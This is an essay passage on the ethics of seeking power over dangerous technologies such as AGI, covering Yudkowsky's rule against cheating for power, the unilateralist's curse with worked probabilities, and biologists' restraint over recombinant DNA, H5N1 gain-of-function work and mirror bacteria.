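The essay that compares a single AGI project to the One Ring considers what would happen if a project gained enough power to take over the world. Every other country, company and person would suddenly be unable to resist it. The essay suggests that common-sense morality might call this evil even if the project meant well and many people ended up happy. By contrast, persuading people to share your values, or growing rich by selling them things they want, is legitimate because they can refuse. A large coalition of nations would be better than a single company, but it would still need its citizens' consent, and they might have little time to give it if AI advanced quickly.

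The essay allows that an illegitimate path to power may sometimes be the best one available. It asks people who take such a path to admit what is wrong with it, since they are then more likely to have looked hard for alternatives. This is more reasonable than an absolute ban, because most people would probably accept a ruler they had not chosen if the only alternative were extinction. But someone who wants power has an incentive to claim that there is no alternative, and may come to believe it.

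### A reason to distrust good arguments for taking power

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that people should not cheat to get power, even when doing so would help their group, because the group will be better off if nobody cheats. He defends this seemingly absurd rule with his evolutionary account of corruption, which implies that taking power will tend to feel righteous whether or not it would help anyone. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

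An invented example shows how it can make sense to refuse power even when seizing it seems right. Suppose 1,000 people each consider seizing power for the common good, and it would do good in only ten cases. Nine of those ten people correctly conclude that they should do it. Of the other 990, 30 percent, or 297 people, wrongly conclude the same. Only about 3 percent of the 306 convinced people are right. All of them may have arguments that seem strong, so a person who is convinced should still refuse.

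The result depends on how easily people deceive themselves. If only 1 percent of the 990 reached the wrong conclusion, about half of those convinced would be right. Nobody has measured the real figure, and the experiments on power and corruption give mixed results. The case for the rule is therefore strongest where a mistake would do great harm or be impossible to undo.

Yudkowsky still judges actions by their results, but he thinks people will get better results by following the rule than by calculating the consequences each time. R. M. Hare had defended ordinary moral rules in a similar way, arguing that only an "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no bias could do without them. Yudkowsky would not impose the rule on an AI system with good judgement and no tendency to become corrupt. He also imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm they do by helping themselves.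 They would need a rule to keep them from refusing to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

The rule forbids gaining power by cheating, but people can still run for office, start a company or write to a president. Frisch and Peierls took their fears to the British government and left the decision to others. The rule is less clear for a new technology, because there may be no laws to break. Even then, deceiving people whose consent is needed could reasonably count as cheating, and so could promising to give up control and then keeping it.

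### When refusing could leave power to someone worse

The essay does not discuss the most obvious objection, that refusing power may leave it to someone worse. Suppose a general learns that a ruthless colleague will stage a coup tomorrow, and thinks he can prevent it by staging one himself tonight. Yudkowsky's rule forbids this, but if the general obeyed it, Weber would hold him partly responsible for what his colleague did next.

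Groups are often wrong when they believe they would handle a dangerous technology more safely than others would. If five groups each believe they would be safer than the other four, at least four of them are mistaken, however honest they all are. A group that seeks control because it believes "better us than them" therefore needs evidence that outsiders can check.

He should also consider other ways to stop his colleague. He could warn the government, tell the other officers, or order his troops to stay in their barracks. Unlike these options, taking power himself would leave him in charge, so if he has rejected them without trying them, he has reason to suspect his own motives.

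Still, if only scrupulous people follow the rule, unscrupulous people will win more often. This is a good reason for scrupulous people to help create institutions that punish cheats. But there may be no time for that, and sometimes there is no authority to appeal to, as between Britain and Germany in 1940. The case for building the bomb was unusually good then, because Germany was a known enemy already at war with Britain, neutral observers could see how it behaved, and Frisch and Peierls wanted the bomb mainly as a deterrent. The weakest part of their argument was that it included no way to ensure that anyone would give up the bomb once the danger had passed.

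### The unilateralist's curse

People can also do harm by acting alone even when they have no selfish bias. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value independently and imperfectly. A harmful action will happen if even one member overestimates its value enough to think it good.

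Suppose each person has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good. The probability that a given person gets it right is 1 − p, and the probability that all N people do is (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 10 percent and there are ten people, P is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

| People who can act alone | Chance that at least one wrongly acts |
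|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Joseph Rotblat may be another example. In 1939 he realised that a chain reaction was possible and at first told nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues and, by this account, started the British bomb project. The account overstates his role, since Frisch and Peierls reached the government separately. Their approach also shows that one scientist's silence achieves little when others can make the same discovery.

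The curse is reversed when any one member of a group can block an action. If ten countries each have a veto and a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 65 percent. A veto over a dangerous technology is less threatening than command of it, but a group in which everyone has a veto may be unable to agree even on safety measures.

### How to lift the curse, and when deference fails

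Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who can act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. The paper describes three ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is to share evidence and talk. This may correct mistaken estimates, but people often still disagree when they have the same facts. Sometimes they cannot share the facts because the information itself is dangerous.

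People can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. A person who is about to act alone should assume that everybody else has decided against it, and ask what that implies about her own judgement. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, she should go ahead if her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 times the typical error, and if four can, an estimate at least as large as the typical error.

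Finally, people can keep their own opinion but let others decide. They might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act on how they think such a vote would go. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, but people are unlikely to adopt that rule, and a majority vote is much less likely to be wrong. If ten people each have an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more are wrong is only about 0.015 percent.

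That figure holds only if their mistakes are independent. If all ten trained in the same laboratory and share a blind spot, they may all make the same mistake, and a vote will not correct it.

It is also unclear who should vote. If only people who can act have a vote, the result leaves out everyone who gave up the necessary skills because they thought the act was wrong, as well as the millions of people whom the act might affect. A country that plans to go ahead whatever the result may not deserve a vote. National laws can recreate the problem between countries, because the most optimistic country will permit what the others forbid.

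Deference fails most clearly when the institution that should decide is itself doing wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that he could also have considered how outsiders were likely to vote. This may justify Ellsberg, but anyone who wants to act alone could justify it the same way by choosing to count people who would agree with them.

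*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession in the original paper that acting alone has often led to progress, so history does not clearly support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right balance. The objection is convincing for reversible acts. A scientist who publishes a wrong theory does little lasting harm, but the benefits of taking many such risks are weak evidence for acting alone when the act could kill millions.

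Another assumption of the model is that the act has the same value whoever does it. The founders of AI companies think it matters a great deal who builds AGI, so the formula does not apply directly to their choice to compete. It fits better when a laboratory is deciding whether to release a dangerous AI model that several others could also release.

### Questions for someone who wants control

These arguments suggest questions that people could ask about their own wish for control. They should write down their answers and show them to others before they gain power, because answering honestly will be harder afterwards.

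**Would I accept this from a rival who gave the same reasons?** In 2017 Musk and his co-founders feared that Demis Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. Musk could have asked whether he would have let Hassabis take initial control of a company on the promise that this would change later. Someone may answer that she is more trustworthy than her rival, but the rival would say the same, so she needs a difference that a neutral person could verify, such as a record of accepting inspections. Sometimes such a difference exists. In 1940, for example, a Swede could tell that Hitler was dangerous without relying on Britain's claims.

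**Who can remove me?** Pettit's kind master could not name anyone. Someone seeking control of a dangerous technology has a useful answer if she can name people who could remove her against her will and explain why they would succeed. A legal right to remove her may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and he was back in five days. If nobody could remove her, she can ask for less power, such as a veto over one dangerous use instead of control of the whole technology.

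People who seek control of a technology because of a danger should be able to say what would show that the danger had passed and they should stop. Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb, and left when he learned that the Germans had given up. Most of his colleagues had no such condition, or found another reason to continue. It also helps if someone else decides whether the condition has been met. Anthropic wrote its own promise to pause, so it could weaken the promise when competition made it hard to keep.

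A fixed end date for emergency powers is easier to enforce than a condition for ending them. For about three centuries, the Roman Republic appointed a dictator in emergencies, usually for a particular task and for no more than six months. Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the title backed by their armies, and neither had to give it up by a set date.

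## Why have biologists sometimes held back?

Biologists have at least three times agreed to postpone or give up experiments they thought might cause a disaster. In 1974 they paused part of the work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 2012 influenza researchers stopped making bird flu viruses that spread between mammals. In 2024 a group of scientists asked everyone not to build bacteria out of mirror-image molecules. All of them could have argued, as Frisch and Peierls did, that somebody else would go ahead anyway.

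### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory phoned the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford to object to an experiment. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the bacteria might spread cancer. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that Berg dismissed the worry at first but dropped the experiment a few months later. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he couldn't say for certain that he and his staff were safe.

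Berg kept the experiment that interested him more, which put bacterial genes into the virus and later contributed to his Nobel Prize. Mertz gave up more than Berg, and in her case somebody else did go ahead. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how another of Berg's students cloned animal genes in bacteria in 1973 with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who ended up with the patents on the method.

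By then the method worked well enough to worry more people. In July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The paper asked only for care in experiments that put animal genes into bacteria, and admitted that the concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, so the request came partly from people who were among the best able to do the work.

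Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium. It lasted about seven months, until some 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They decided that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, only a few experiments had to wait, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

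In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules, which for some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who disobeyed. It relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most of this work was no longer regulated. The danger was apparently much smaller than some had feared, but nobody could have known that in 1974.

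### Did restraint keep scientists in charge?

According to Michigan Public (2025), lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead, less sympathetic outsiders would step in. Legislators proposed various controls in the following years, but none became law. Berg and Singer wrote with satisfaction that "restrictive national legislation was avoided". A critic could therefore say that the scientists were seeking autonomy, and gave up a few experiments for a few months to keep the power to decide about everything else.

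Fear of legislation does not seem to explain how the restraint began. Berg dropped the SV40 experiment in 1971, when his critic was another scientist and no law seemed likely. But that fear may well have helped the participants at Asilomar to agree.

The organisers also kept the agenda narrow. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants, and nobody came from Science for the People, a group of radical scientists who opposed genetic engineering. Berg and Singer say the organisers deliberately left out ethical questions because time was short and the applications were still speculative. David Baltimore, a co-organiser, ruled out discussion of biological weapons, although he told the meeting that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for making them. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern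 themselves. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* describes the Asilomar that people remember as a "mythic construct" and calls for more democratic deliberation about gene editing.

Scientists didn't decide everything, though. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered its own rules in 1976 and treated the research as a local public health question.

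The prospect of profit complicates the flattering account of why biologists held back. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. The university argued that a patent would help it control the technology for safety, much as American officials had defended the atomic patents. Yi finds little evidence that it did. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that came out of Asilomar during the commercial race to clone the insulin gene. The moratorium held while the gains were mostly scientific and everyone had stopped together, but scientists followed the rules less reliably once there was a product to sell.

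### Bird flu

Influenza researchers paused their work only after they had the results that caused alarm. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version of the H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. Fouchier gave the virus a few mutations and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. Kawaoka combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic virus. Both teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic in nature and which mutations to watch for. Critics feared that there would be an accident or that somebody would use the published methods to make a weapon.

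In December 2011 an American government advisory board asked both teams to leave important details out of their papers. On 20 January 2012, during the public argument, 39 influenza researchers including Fouchier and Kawaoka announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They agreed not to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and not to experiment with the ferret viruses they already had, but they kept studying strains that appeared in nature. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments discuss the rules.

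The pause lasted a year, during which the advisory board changed its mind and both papers appeared in full. In January 2013 the researchers announced that work could resume in countries that had settled their rules, but that those who depended on American money should wait for the US government. The researchers had given up time, but they kept their results and the right to continue. They had also acted under much more outside pressure than Berg had.

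Governments then took over much of the decision. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories, the White House imposed a halt on new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The halt lasted until December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it. Reviewers approved new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka, but the public learned of this from journalists in 2019, and critics objected to the secrecy.

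The argument became more bitter after the COVID-19 pandemic, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. In 2024 the Biden administration wrote broader rules, due to take effect in May 2025. The day before they did, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for what he called dangerous gain-of-function research, and a new policy within 120 days. The deadline passed without a new policy. More than a decade after the voluntary pause, American officials and scientists still disagreed about which experiments were too dangerous and who should decide.

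### Mirror life

The scientists who warned about mirror life renounced something nobody could yet do. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

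In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Some of the 38 scientists had long hoped to do so, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They changed their minds after examining how the bacteria might live outside the laboratory.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the pieces that immune cells use to recognise an invader, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. They could also find food, since many bacteria can grow on nutrients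 that have no handedness. If all this is right, mirror bacteria could spread through many ecosystems and kill a large fraction of plant and animal species.

Adamala and colleagues did not think Asilomar's remedy would work for mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium that needs special laboratory food might evolve to live without it, or escape through human error. Even if neither happened, another team could remove the safeguard fairly easily once the bacterium had been built. They therefore proposed that funders refuse to support work on building mirror bacteria and that governments consider laws against it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would still allow most work on synthetic cells and research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The restrictions would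 end only if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous.

By holding back on mirror bacteria, these biologists are giving up fairly little for now. They thought the bacteria were at least a decade away and would have few benefits that scientists could not get by other means. The limits they proposed also leave most of their own work unrestricted, which recalls the criticism of Asilomar. But they asked for laws, which many biologists in the 1970s hoped to avoid, so a wish to keep outsiders away explains less of their conduct than it did of the earlier group's.

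Discussions of mirror life far outnumbered decisions about it in 2025 and 2026. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to examine the findings. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on a Russian-language news site, reports a later conference in Singapore on 28 September 2026, a warning from the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers, and a strategy from the research organisation RAND for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. None of these is binding on laboratories. Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) reports that some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026.

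Ireland (2026) observes in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that prevention is proving difficult even though nearly all experts agree on the goal. One difficulty is deciding where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, could make mirror drugs much more cheaply, but it would also bring researchers closer to making a mirror cell. The danger remains uncertain because nobody has observed a mirror organism. According to kz24.news, British science advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

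### What made restraint possible?

Several conditions could explain why these scientists held back. The entries for bird flu and mirror life are rougher than those for recombinant DNA, because historians have had less time to study those two cases.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable groups | No, several and growing | Yes | Nobody capable yet |
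| Small immediate gains | Only commercially | Partly, since the main results were in hand | Yes |
| No military rival | Scientists acted as if there were none, but there was | No known rival | No known rival |
| Shared professional norms | Strong | Weaker, with open disagreement | Strong so far |
| Risk to the researchers | Yes, an early worry | Yes | Yes, along with everyone else |

The recombinant DNA case shows that scientists can hold back even in a field that isn't small. The National Library of Medicine credits the scientists' sense of professional obligation and their habit of taking guidance from NIH committees. Having one dominant funder may also have helped in some of the ways that having only a few groups would. A small field doesn't guarantee restraint, however. In 1939 Szilard and a few other physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing data that might help Germany, a precedent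 that Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared with the 1974 moratorium. Only a few laboratories were involved, but a French team led by Frédéric Joliot published anyway.

The risk to researchers probably encouraged restraint in 1971, because biochemists who feared for their own health had a personal reason to be cautious. But bird flu researchers also faced personal risk before 2012, and they relied on protective equipment and continued their work. Physicists at Los Alamos accepted risks too. Personal danger seems to encourage restraint mainly when people doubt that their precautions work.

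Cobb reports that before Asilomar, the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme, code-named FERMENT, to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. The scientists at Asilomar did not behave as though they were in a race with it. If they had known about the programme, some might have argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead. So people may be able to hold back when they wrongly believe they have no rival, but their restraint may do nothing to stop a rival they don't know about.

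Because scientists held back in all three cases, these cases cannot show that any condition is necessary or sufficient. A norm can also fail because of one person. Leading scientists had called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, but in 2018 He Jiankui announced in China that he had done so and that twin girls had been born.

In each of the three episodes, biologists gave up a small part of their field and kept the rest. That was easier than dismantling finished weapons, as South Africa did. The bird flu pause, like OpenAI's pauses in training, came only after something had caused alarm. Having little to give up may be the most important condition for restraint, because it also explains why the rules came under strain during the insulin race, when following them meant giving up more.

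Restraint on mirror life will become harder to maintain as the technology gets cheaper. Suppose each group able to build a mirror bacterium has a 2 percent chance per year of breaking the agreement, independently of the others. With five such groups, the chance that all of them keep it for ten years is about 36 percent (0.98⁵⁰). With fifty groups, it is about one in 24,000. This is a reason to restrict the essential components early, as Adamala and colleagues propose, so that fewer groups become able to build a mirror bacterium.
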